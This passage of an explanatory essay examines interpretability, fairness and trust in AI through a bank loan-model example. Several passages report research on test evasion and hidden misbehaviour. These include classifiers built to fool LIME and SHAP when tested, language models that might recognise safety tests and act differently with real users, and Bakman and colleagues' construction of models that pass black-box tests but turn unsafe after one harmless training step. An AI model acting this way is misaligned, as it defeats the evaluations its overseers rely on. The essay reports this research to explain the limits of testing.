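At a real bank, somebody would have to draw the causal graph, and a mistake in it could make the model ignore the wrong things. Data alone generally isn't enough to determine which arrows are correct. Binkyte and colleagues accept that the graph also doesn't determine whether a causal effect is fair. For large language models, whose causal structure nobody can write down in full, they rely mainly on indirect methods such as varied training data, which offer weaker guarantees. They also admit that some tensions may have no solution, so their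 title overstates what they argue.

### Which conflicts are unavoidable

A better technique may resolve a conflict between existing techniques, but a conflict between goals remains whatever method the bank uses. Only a proof can show that a conflict is unavoidable, and it applies only under the definitions and conditions it assumes.

The clearest example concerns fairness alone. Suppose again that 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A would repay, and 300 of 1,000 in group B. In each group, the bank approves 80% of the people who would repay, and 80% of the people it approves do repay. It therefore approves 600 people in group A, including 120 of the 400 who would default (30%), and 300 people in group B, including 60 of the 700 who would default (8.6%).

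The first two rates are equal across the groups, so the third must be unequal. No algorithm can equalise all three at these repayment rates unless everyone it approves repays, so the bank has to decide which rate matters most.

Liu and colleagues report a proof by Cummings and colleagues that differential privacy and exact equal opportunity are incompatible. The result has to exclude useless models, since a bank that approved everyone without looking at any data would satisfy both requirements. Cummings and colleagues also showed that a model can combine differential privacy with approximate fairness. The incompatibility may therefore matter little in practice to a bank that can tolerate a small gap in approval rates.

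| Conflict | What researchers have established |
|---|---|
| Exact gradients and a secret linear formula | Unavoidable, because the gradient is the list of weights |
| Several measures of group fairness | Unavoidable when groups repay at different rates and predictions are imperfect |
| Differential privacy and exact equal opportunity | Proved for useful models, but approximate fairness is possible |
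| Accuracy and robustness | Proved for an artificial task |
| Accuracy and interpretability | No general proof, and often no conflict on noisy tabular data |
| Private training and faithful explanations | Found in experiments with current methods |
| Adversarial training and fairness | Found in experiments, and a modified training method aims to achieve both |

Most conflicts that involve interpretability are in the weaker categories. The main exception is the conflict with secrecy, which exists almost by definition, because a complete and faithful explanation of a model reveals what the model does. A bank can protect its formula by giving partial explanations, but it then has to decide what to leave out.

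### Balancing the requirements or optimising them together

NIST recommends balancing the characteristics of trustworthy AI according to the context in which a system is used. It says, for example, that interpretability may have to be traded off against privacy or accuracy. According to NIST, analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake. NIST says the decision should be "both transparent and appropriately justifiable".

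This is sensible but does little to help the bank find good options. Cresswell suggests multi-objective optimisation, which gives every requirement a numerical measure and searches for models that do well on all of them. The aim is to find the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which improving any one measure would worsen another.

Suppose the bank has a network and three decision trees. The network is 84% accurate, with an approval gap of 12 percentage points. Tree 1 is 83% accurate, with a gap of 6 points and 7 endings. Tree 2 is also 83% accurate, but has a gap of 9 points and 12 endings. Tree 3 is 81% accurate, with a gap of 2 points and 5 endings. The bank can discard Tree 2 without debating values, because Tree 1 is at least as good on every measure. Choosing among the network, Tree 1 and Tree 3 requires judging how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller gap or a more readable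 model.

For simple models, this kind of search is already practical. Rudin and colleagues describe software that lists every sufficiently accurate small tree for a dataset, including 1,365 trees for the COMPAS records. An analyst can then search the list for one that also meets a fairness target. But if the bank publishes the list, it weakens the privacy of its training data. Vidal and Ferry report that releasing several models trained on the same data makes that data easier to reconstruct.

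The results depend on the quality of the measures. The number of endings is a reasonable proxy for how readable a tree is, but there is no comparable number for a large neural network. An optimiser may also exploit a poor proxy, for example by finding a tree with very few endings but questions that nobody understands.

Optimisation also cannot replace the judgement NIST asks for, though it can hide that judgement in a formula. If the bank tells the software to minimise the error rate plus half the approval gap, it has decided that reducing the gap by two points is worth one extra error per 100 applicants. Tree 1 and Tree 3 then tie for best, each with a total of 20. A slightly higher weight on the gap would favour Tree 3, and a slightly lower one would favour Tree 1.

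## Whether trust requires interpretability

A bank that has to balance its requirements needs to know whether it could give up interpretability altogether. Many people think it couldn't, at least for decisions as serious as loans, because nobody should trust a system without understanding it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Relying on an AI system in serious matters needs a justification.
2. The justification has to include knowledge of why the system decides as it does.
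3. Interpretability supplies that knowledge.

Almost everyone agrees that serious reliance on a system needs a justification. Critics mostly deny that the justification must include knowledge of why the system decides as it does, because good test results might be enough. Only experiments can show whether a readable model or a set of LIME scores would give the bank's loan officers this knowledge in a form they can use. Interpretability seems to supply it by definition, since interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a system. But the bank would be buying the model or the scores, and the definition doesn't guarantee that either would help its loan officers understand the system.

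### Warranted and unwarranted trust

The argument concerns well-founded trust, which Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call warranted trust. In their account, a person trusts a model when she believes it can keep a particular "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating, and accepts the risk that it won't. In credit scoring, one of their examples, the loan officer runs the risk that a borrower the model approved will default. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact keep the contract, and a person's trust in it is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust.

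One can test whether trust is warranted by changing the model and seeing whether the trust changes. Suppose the bank secretly replaces its network with one that guesses, but keeps the same screen. If the officer's trust falls as the mistakes accumulate, it was at least partly warranted. If it stays the same, it probably came from the screen. Unwarranted trust can be harmless while the model is good, but the officer would have trusted a bad model just as much.

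Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, which people learn about through tests, experience or an expert's opinion. Interpretability contributes directly only to intrinsic trust, and isn't sufficient even for that. Somebody who knows nothing about lending could follow every question in a three-level decision tree without knowing whether they were the right questions.

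Explanations can make a model more useful without changing its predictions. To adapt one of Jacovi and Miller's examples, suppose a model is right about 90% of salaried loan applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. Overall, it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who learns of the pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite for the rest. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends on knowing when it is right, not only how often. This seems correct, but the bank could have found the pattern without an explanation, by comparing test results for the two groups.

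If extrinsic trust can be warranted, trusting a model doesn't always require knowing why it decides as it does. Anyone who argues that trust requires interpretability must therefore give some reason to think that evidence from behaviour is inadequate.

### Relying on what works without knowing why

The usual counterexample comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argues that AI should not have to meet a higher standard than medicine does, according to *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026), which defends explainability against this view. London thinks that where the underlying causes are poorly understood, putting explanations ahead of accuracy can harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

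An explanation can make a bad treatment look good. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

The comparison with aspirin supports trust only in systems tested about as well as a drug. In clinical trials, researchers give a treatment to randomly chosen patients and compare them with the others. The bank tests its network on past loans, so it has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. To match a drug trial, it would have to lend to a random sample of the applicants its network rejects, which it would probably be reluctant to do. Suppliers also update their models, whereas aspirin stays the same.

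Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general theory, called computational reliabilism. It holds that people have good reason to believe an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Four indicators help to establish this:

- Verification and validation compare the algorithm's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
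- Robustness analysis checks whether a result reflects the model's core features or is an artefact of how somebody built it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses shows how similar systems have performed.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgements of people who know the field.

This standard is more demanding than a good score on a test set. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

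Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation methods only move the problem, because they explain an opaque algorithm with a second algorithm, whose output the analyst then needs a reason to believe. This is a fair objection to LIME, but it is much weaker against a three-level tree, which people can read without another algorithm. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent about transparency, by which they mean making an algorithm's inner workings interpretable. They say that their theory does not require it, but later propose it as an extra indicator and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

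They conclude that a reliable algorithm can justify a belief without justifying an action. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the algorithm and are putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the original paper's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they begin with this gap between belief and action. Interpretability would not settle how to act either, because the bank could know exactly how its model arrived at a risk of 0.25 and still have to decide whether 0.2 is the right limit.

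Maya Krishnan, another philosopher whose view Buijsman discusses, asks what people want interpretability for. If they want to justify their beliefs, a reliable process can do that. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can compare outcomes between groups and correct the model with existing techniques, without having to interpret it. Krishnan worries that treating interpretability as the goal leads people to overlook such alternatives.

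She seems to be right about detecting discrimination, as the postcode rule showed, but her case is weaker for finding its cause. Her strategy also works only for purposes that people can state in advance and test for.

### When good test results stop being evidence

Suppose the network correctly classifies 90% of 10,000 test applicants. The sampling margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points, so the bank can be very confident in the figure for similar applicants. But it may be a poor guide to the network's accuracy for people who apply during a recession, when spurious cues in the old records can stop working. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that some researchers see extensive testing as a partial substitute for understanding, but say it is unclear how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and diverse enough.

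A medical case shows how a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Tests on the same hospitals' records would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. A doctor who could read the model would probably have noticed the rule and questioned it. She might also have avoided the problem without reading the model, by recognizing that the records showed who died after receiving the usual care, while the hospital needed to know who would die without it.

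Grote takes a pragmatic view in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it prevents models from working under new conditions or worsens the decisions clinicians make with them. This view is more plausible than requiring interpretability in every case, because it lets the need for interpretability vary with how and where people use a model.

Tests also provide weak evidence about a model that behaves differently when tested, as Slack and colleagues' discriminatory classifiers did to fool LIME and SHAP. A language model that could recognise a safety test might similarly pass it and then behave differently with real users. More realistic tests make this harder, but test outputs alone cannot rule it out.

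### Identical models that change differently

Even a perfect test covers only the current version of a model, and developers often train models further after testing them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that even unlimited black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, cannot guarantee that the model will stay aligned after an update. The paper counts a model as aligned if it never gives any of a specified set of forbidden outputs. A single training step on harmless data can be enough to make an aligned model misaligned.

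The idea behind the proof also works for a model with only two parameters, u and v, and the output uvx. In a balanced version, u = 1 and v = 1. In a lopsided version, u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both return x for every input, so no black-box test can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on a harmless example with x = 1 and a correct answer of 1.1. If the loss is ½(uvx − y)² and the step size is 0.1, each parameter increases by 0.01 times the value of the other:

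| | Before | u after | v after | Output for x = 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Lopsided | 1 | 10.001 | 0.2 | 2.00 |

The balanced model moves slightly towards 1.1, while the lopsided one far overshoots it. Bakman and colleagues apply the same idea to larger networks. They replace the weights of two successive linear layers, W₁ and W₂, with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹. A and its inverse cancel, so every output stays the same, but the network now responds differently to training. Their proof shows how to choose A so that one update produces a given forbidden output. The number of forbidden outputs hidden this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden parameters.

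They also tried this with two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, using a training procedure instead of the exact construction. They trained altered versions to behave well at first and badly after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. On a set of harmful requests, the altered Llama gave safe answers 95.4% of the time before the step and 8.5% after it, while the original Llama stayed above 97%. The effect depended on the update, since the altered Llama still gave safe answers 92.3% of the time after a step on mathematics problems.

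Bakman and colleagues had to create such models deliberately, so their experiments show that these models are possible, but not how likely ordinary training is to produce them. The researchers do not claim that it commonly does. The bank could also protect itself by retesting the network after each update, before using it, although this is harder with models that keep learning while in use.

The result is not a direct argument for interpretability either. Seeing that 10 and 0.1 are far apart requires access to the parameters and some mathematics, but it doesn't require knowing why the model gives its outputs. Bakman and colleagues call for evaluation methods that examine models' internals, but they don't offer one that could certify a large model.

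Justified reliance therefore does not always require knowing why a system decides as it does. Good tests can justify relying on a fixed model for cases like those in the test. As the bank moves away from those conditions, it needs other evidence, which may come from knowing how the model works.

### Whether people use what they can read

Knowing how a model works helps the bank only if somebody can act on that knowledge. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. They had a version with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. All versions gave the same rounded predictions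 for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour there had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then assessed twelve new ones. Most of them guessed what a model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves, while a comparison group had no model. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at guessing their model's predictions, which made it the most interpretable version by that measure. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed an eight-feature black box. This mattered because, on average, participants with a model would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying its predictions.

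The final apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made its prediction far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

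weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. This weight again did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the model's internal weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

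The researchers suspected that people who saw the model's weights corrected it less because the weights distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a warning that the apartment was unusual. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one. The researchers had also stopped asking people to guess the model's predictions, so those guesses could not have anchored anyone's estimates. Their explanation, information overload, therefore seems plausible.

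The participants were laypeople using one simple model for one task. They received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50, so they lost nothing by following a bad prediction. Jacovi and Miller define trust as requiring risk, so the experiments may provide little evidence about trust. A loan officer whose bonus depended on repayments might look more carefully at the predictions.

The design of the experiments also points to a benefit of interpretability. The researchers could invent an apartment that would fool the model because they had seen how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Reading the model helped the people looking for faults in advance, even though it did not help the people using it case by case. The bank might get more from a readable model by having an analyst inspect it than by showing its weights to every loan officer. Analysts can also be too trusting, however, and Jacovi and Miller cite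 a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists placed unwarranted trust in models.

Whether a loan officer improves on the model depends on which decisions she overrides. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, c the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that she spoils. The share of final decisions that are right is

a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

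If a model is right 85% of the time, and its user corrects 30% of its wrong answers but overrides 10% of its right ones, together they are right 81% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. To improve on the model, she has to correct its wrong answers at more than 5.7 times the rate at which she overrides its right ones. With a model that is 95% accurate, the ratio has to exceed 19. An explanation that merely makes her agree with the model more reduces both rates. To improve her decisions reliably, it has to help her tell right answers from wrong ones.

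People often find it difficult to judge when to rely on an AI system. Buijsman describes a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues in which participants tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% of the time with a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. A 2022 study by Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem, too much reliance, among 181 professional recruiters. Those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and made worse decisions than those with a 75% accurate one.

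Buijsman uses such findings to argue that even people who care only about outcomes should want explainability. The findings show that an accurate system can lead to bad decisions, but not that explanations would prevent this, and Buijsman concedes that current explanations typically don't get people to rely on AI appropriately. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can make clinicians working with AI more accurate. Both could be right, since an explanation may direct a person's attention towards the unusual feature of a case or away from it.

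Over-reliance also complicates the popular compromise of accepting unexplainable AI as long as a person makes the final decision. Blackman, in a review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability. If the person making the final decision copies the system's answer almost every time, the system is effectively autonomous.

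### Reasons owed to the people affected

A refused applicant might object even to a very reliable model. If the bank's network is right about 99% of applicants, she still can't tell from that figure whether she is in the other 1%. If nobody tells her that her debts counted against her, she may never discover that the bank has recorded them wrongly.

Some philosophers therefore argue that institutions owe people explanations of important decisions, however good the decisions are on average. Buijsman notes that Vredenburgh bases this duty on people's ability to speak up for themselves, Lazar on the legitimacy of the decision and Vaassen on personal autonomy. European law recognises a similar duty in the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act.

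It is less clear what sort of reason the applicant is owed. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a motivating reason, which explains why an agent acted, from a normative reason, which justifies the action. They argue that an effective explanation should supply the motivating reason, and that post-hoc methods are supposed to do this but supply normative reasons at most. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) seem to disagree in *All you need is…. justification*, although Savulescu co-wrote both papers. They argue that showing why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust, contestability and planning better than revealing how the algorithm works.

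Suppose again that the network refuses someone because of her postcode, and that her large debts would have been enough to justify the refusal. If she only wants to know whether the decision was correct, the debts are a sufficient answer. But they are a poor basis for planning. She might spend two years paying them off, only for the network to refuse her again because she hasn't moved. She could contest the new refusal as unjustified, but she would have been better off knowing about the postcode from the start. She would also need to know about it to complain of discrimination.

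Durán and Jongsma are less worried about opacity in medicine. A patient needs a doctor who can explain the possible treatments and what they would involve, and the doctor can often do this without explaining the algorithm that ranked them. In their view, a lack of choice threatens a patient's autonomy more than opacity does. This is persuasive in the case of patients, who can refuse a treatment. But loan applicants don't choose among the bank's decisions, so an explanation may be their only way to influence the next one.

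Buijsman argues that the duty applies to the decision, not necessarily to the AI system. A bank could use an opaque network to look for inconsistencies in applicants' documents, then have an officer decide using written lending rules. The officer could fully explain a refusal without mentioning the network's calculations. Buijsman would rule out arrangements in which the system effectively decides and a person merely checks its output.

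This proposal depends on the officer's stated reasons being her real ones. If she sees a risk score first, she may look for reasons to agree with it, and the applicant would get a justification that had little to do with the refusal. The bank could reduce this danger by having her record a decision before she sees the score, much as participants did in the third apartment experiment. It could also replace the network with a readable scorecard, which on noisy loan data might be as accurate or nearly so. Even then, a true reason might be a bad one. If a rule refused everyone in a postcode, those applicants would have a clear explanation but would still be entitled to complain.

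### Relying on machines without trusting them

Some philosophers also hold that nobody can trust a machine, however well they understand it. If a shelf collapses, its owner may be annoyed, but she hasn't been betrayed, as she might be if a friend broke a promise. On this view, trust makes sense only toward someone who can make and break commitments. The bank's network can't do this, so the officer can rely on it but not trust it.

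Jacovi and Miller distinguish trust from reliance by what the user believes. They call it trust when a person attributes intentions to a system, and suggest that trust in other automation can be considered reliance. A loan officer who sees the network as a sort of colleague can trust it, while one who sees it as an instrument like a thermometer relies on it. This describes people's attitudes well but does not answer the objection, since the first officer may be wrong to see the network that way.

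The argument for interpretability still holds despite the objection, because its premises concern reliance. People need good grounds for relying on a bridge, even if they don't trust it in the way they trust a friend. The objection does shift trust from the network to its developer. Jacovi and Miller say that a contract implies an obligation on the developer, and a developer, unlike a network, can break a promise. An applicant who trusts the bank and its supplier needs evidence that they are honest and competent, which might come from published test results, audits or a record of compensating people for mistakes. Interpretability can help by letting an independent expert check the supplier's claims about the model, even if the applicant could never understand the model herself.

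## The research communities that study interpretability

Several communities study interpretability, and they have different conferences, vocabularies and reasons for caring about it. An independent expert checking a supplier's claims about a loan model might calculate feature attributions for refused applicants, ask whether those applicants can contest the decision, or search the network for components that respond to a postcode. Which of these she thinks of first probably depends on where she trained.

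### Explainable AI and the fairness community

DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and funded research teams until 2021. The programme aimed to help people who use AI systems, such as intelligence analysts, understand the systems, know when to trust them and manage them effectively. The teams therefore built explanation interfaces as well as models, and tested them on users. At the bank, this approach would mainly serve the loan officer, because the applicant doesn't use the model.

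Research on the subject grew quickly after the programme began. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018 and 1,963 from 2024. They link this growth to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. DARPA's funding and the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, fit the timing of the first increase equally well, and yearly totals can't separate the effects of the three.

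The totals also depend heavily on the search phrase. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that interpretable AI makes up only a fraction of the literature. This fits the 64 publications found for 2024 under "interpretable artificial intelligence", but "interpretable machine learning" returned 960 in the same database and year. "Mechanistic interpretability" returned 23, though they point out that much of the work in that field appears on blogs and forums that the databases don't cover.

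The fairness and accountability community is concerned first with people like the refused applicant. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes it as part of AI ethics, a wider field that draws on critical theory and social studies of science and concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause. Its main conference, now called FAccT, began in 2018. For these researchers, transparency means making automated decisions interpretable to the people they affect.

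When a system treats a group badly, these researchers tend to look beyond the model, at historical inequities in the data and at the institution that uses the system. They might ask who chose the bank's limit of 0.2 and whom an applicant can appeal to, but explaining the network's calculations would not answer either question.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Two other communities study the internals of language models, often with the same methods. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts the history of both to explain why researchers disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" means.

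The older community works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. By 2016 its members were publishing studies of how neural networks represent grammar. They trained probes on the networks' activations, examined which earlier words a network attended to, and linked individual neurons to properties such as sentiment. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

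The newer community began by studying image classifiers. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant using gradients to highlight important pixels, a method researchers increasingly distrusted. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his group's study of circuits from that method. Several members of the group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They compared their work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

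One of their best-known findings concerns induction heads. A language model that has read "ABABA" can predict that B comes next. Some of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, locate a previous A, and others attend to the B that followed it. This explains the prediction in terms of what parts of the network do, whereas a gradient would only show which letters the prediction was sensitive to.

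According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people now use "mechanistic" in four ways:

- In the narrow technical sense, it describes research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network.
- In the broad technical sense, it describes any research on a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it describes any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
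- In the broad cultural sense, it describes all interpretability research on AI, especially on language models.

Suppose an analyst trains a probe to predict applicants' ethnicity from the activations of the bank's network. Her work is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, because she hasn't shown that the network uses the information. If she then alters those activations and the bank's decisions change, her work is mechanistic in both technical senses. LIME, which needs only inputs and outputs, could count as mechanistic only in the cultural senses.

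Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not qualify, because they don't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this definition would exclude most early work in the field.

The cultural uses of "mechanistic", which refer to a research community, are the ones that can mislead a regulator or a bank. A supplier that promises a "mechanistic" analysis may mean that it will provide evidence of causes, or only that it hired researchers from that community.

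### How the two communities separated

Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the split mainly to culture. Many mechanistic researchers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning. They had often joined because of arguments that language models threaten human existence and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and in private chat groups. Some opposed publication because it might help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know that the mechanistic community was growing, and mechanistic researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest.

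When mechanistic papers began to appear at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers ignored years of earlier work. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked on social media that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Technical definitions mattered little at the time, as an influential guide by Neel Nanda shows. Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic. In this technique, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although two papers from 2020 had already applied it to neural networks. But Nanda did not count the 2022 paper's editing method as mechanistic, even though it relies on activation patching.

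The lost history matters to anyone who relies on the results. NLP researchers had found that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so a probe's success partly reflected the probe itself. Sparse autoencoders, which mechanistic researchers adopted later, face many of the same criticisms, including the lack of proof that the model uses what the method finds. An auditor who had read only the newer literature might discover these problems only after relying on the results.

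Saphra and Wiegreffe have both published in the NLP tradition, and they support their account with a reading of the literature and social media posts rather than counts of who cites whom. They are still fair to the mechanistic community, crediting it with most of the field's new energy and money. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much the same account, but they cite *Mechanistic?* for it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also say that both communities share the goal of AI safety. Saphra and Wiegreffe associate that goal mainly with the mechanistic community, and say the two share scientific curiosity and a belief that people should understand the tools they use.

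By 2024, the two communities were becoming less separate. NLP researchers increasingly called their own work mechanistic, partly because grants and prospective students went to people who did, and speakers from each community appeared at the other's events.

### Explainability at the TrustNLP workshop

The papers at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy NLP, give a rough measure of how interest in explanation has changed. The workshop published Brandl and colleagues' study of fairness and explainability in 2024 and Bakman and colleagues' proof about black-box tests in 2026. Gupta and colleagues, who include organisers of the workshop, classified all 144 papers in its proceedings from 2021 to 2026.

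They used six categories: fairness and bias, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and safety, truthfulness, and explainability. A paper could belong to more than one. One of the researchers labelled every paper from its title and abstract, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon Nova Lite 2.0, did the same independently. All three agreed completely on 87 papers, or 60%. For the rest, the researcher reviewed the models' suggestions and made the final decision.

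To measure agreement on each category, Gupta and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of papers on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. About a fifth of the papers concern explainability. Two annotators who each gave that label to a random fifth of the papers would agree on 68% of them, so raw agreement overstates how consistently annotators apply the label.

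For explainability, the human's labels agreed with Sonnet's at a kappa of 0.74 and with Nova's at 0.65, which at those labelling rates means agreement on about 92% and 89% of papers. Agreement was high on privacy, at 0.88 for both models, and lowest on machine ethics and safety, at 0.53 and 0.51. The explainability counts are therefore usable, although one person made the final choices after seeing the models' answers.

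| Year | Papers in the edition | Explainability papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 2023 | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| 2024 | 21 | 3 | 14% |
| 2025 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| 2026 | 41 | 13 | 32% |

Gupta and colleagues describe explainability's path as U-shaped. It had by far its most papers in 2026, but its share of that year's edition had recovered to only about half the 2021 level. In one passage they also give the number of 2026 papers as 11, which would make the share 27%.

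The comparison between 2021 and 2026 is unreliable because 2021 has only eight papers, so each accounts for 12.5 percentage points. The increase from 2025 to 2026 is better supported. If the 15 explainability papers from those two years were distributed at random among all 79 papers, the chance of two or fewer falling in 2025 would be less than 1%.

They attribute the return of explainability to mechanistic methods such as sparse autoencoders, probes and activation editing. This fits most of the 13 papers, but judging by their titles, one presents a set of Korean legal questions, another compares models' explanations of their own answers with human ones, and a third looks for words that signal deceptive reviews. Some of the mechanistic papers also report problems with these methods. For example, Sahoo and colleagues found that probes which seemed to detect different kinds of reasoning were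 detecting the task's format.

### Whether research topics follow new capabilities

Gupta and colleagues also claim that the workshop's topics lag behind events in AI. Their main example is the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Robustness and truthfulness had no papers in 2021 or 2022, then six each in 2023. Privacy had one paper in those first two years combined and six in 2023.

The workshop's mix of topics probably changed in 2023, although some topics would have appeared for the first time anyway because the workshop more than tripled in size. If robustness had always had its 2023 share, six papers in 28, the chance of finding none among the 16 earlier papers would be only about 2%. The same is true of truthfulness.

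It is unclear whether ChatGPT changed this research. Judging by their titles, four of the six robustness papers from 2023 had no obvious need for a chat model. They covered backdoors in the older model BERT, attacks on Chinese and Tibetan text, and why some examples are easier to attack than others. The truthfulness papers are more consistent with such a change, since one is about whether evaluations of ChatGPT can be trusted.

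The return of explainability is a weaker example. Gupta and colleagues link it to the rise of AI agents and of models that handle images and sound. But they also say that old questions return when new methods make them tractable, which would make the methods the cause. Within the same few years, mechanistic researchers started publishing at academic venues and funders took an interest. The study has no comparison group that could separate these possible causes.

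Important new models also come out every year, so almost any change of topic will follow a release. In their conclusion, Gupta and colleagues describe a stable delay of several months between an event and the research that follows it, but nobody can measure a delay in months from an annual workshop. They admit that they noticed the pattern in retrospect and don't know whether it will continue.

A study of the TrustNLP workshop checked whether it is typical by using Sonnet to classify 2,169 papers from four larger NLP conferences, selected for title words such as "fairness" and "interpretability". The overall mix of topics was similar, which is some evidence that the workshop is typical. But the comparison combines all the years, so it can't show whether the share of papers on explainability also fell and rose elsewhere. A proper test of whether capability events affect research topics would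 list the events in advance, date papers by submission, and compare topics that an event should affect with topics that it shouldn't.

### What trust benchmarks measure

Gupta and colleagues took all their categories except explainability from two benchmarks for language models, DecodingTrust and TrustLLM. They had to add explainability because neither benchmark scores it. DecodingTrust (2023) tests GPT models for toxicity, stereotypes, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. TrustLLM (2024) compares more than a dozen models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It also lists transparency as a principle but, according to Gupta and colleagues, has no test for it.

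The benchmarks' own categories would have left at least 19 of the 29 explainability papers without a label, because explainability is their only label. Five of the workshop's eight papers from 2021 would have been left out of the analysis.

The omission of interpretability is understandable because a benchmark of this kind scores many models' answers to the same prompts. Scorers can find false statements and stereotypes in those answers, but they can't tell from them whether anyone understands the model. Understanding also depends on the audience, so a single score per model would be hard to define.

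When interpretability is not scored, a developer can improve its results on every scored requirement while its model becomes harder to understand, and the results will not show it. Researchers who work on scored requirements can also point to a number when they claim progress, which probably helps them get published and funded.

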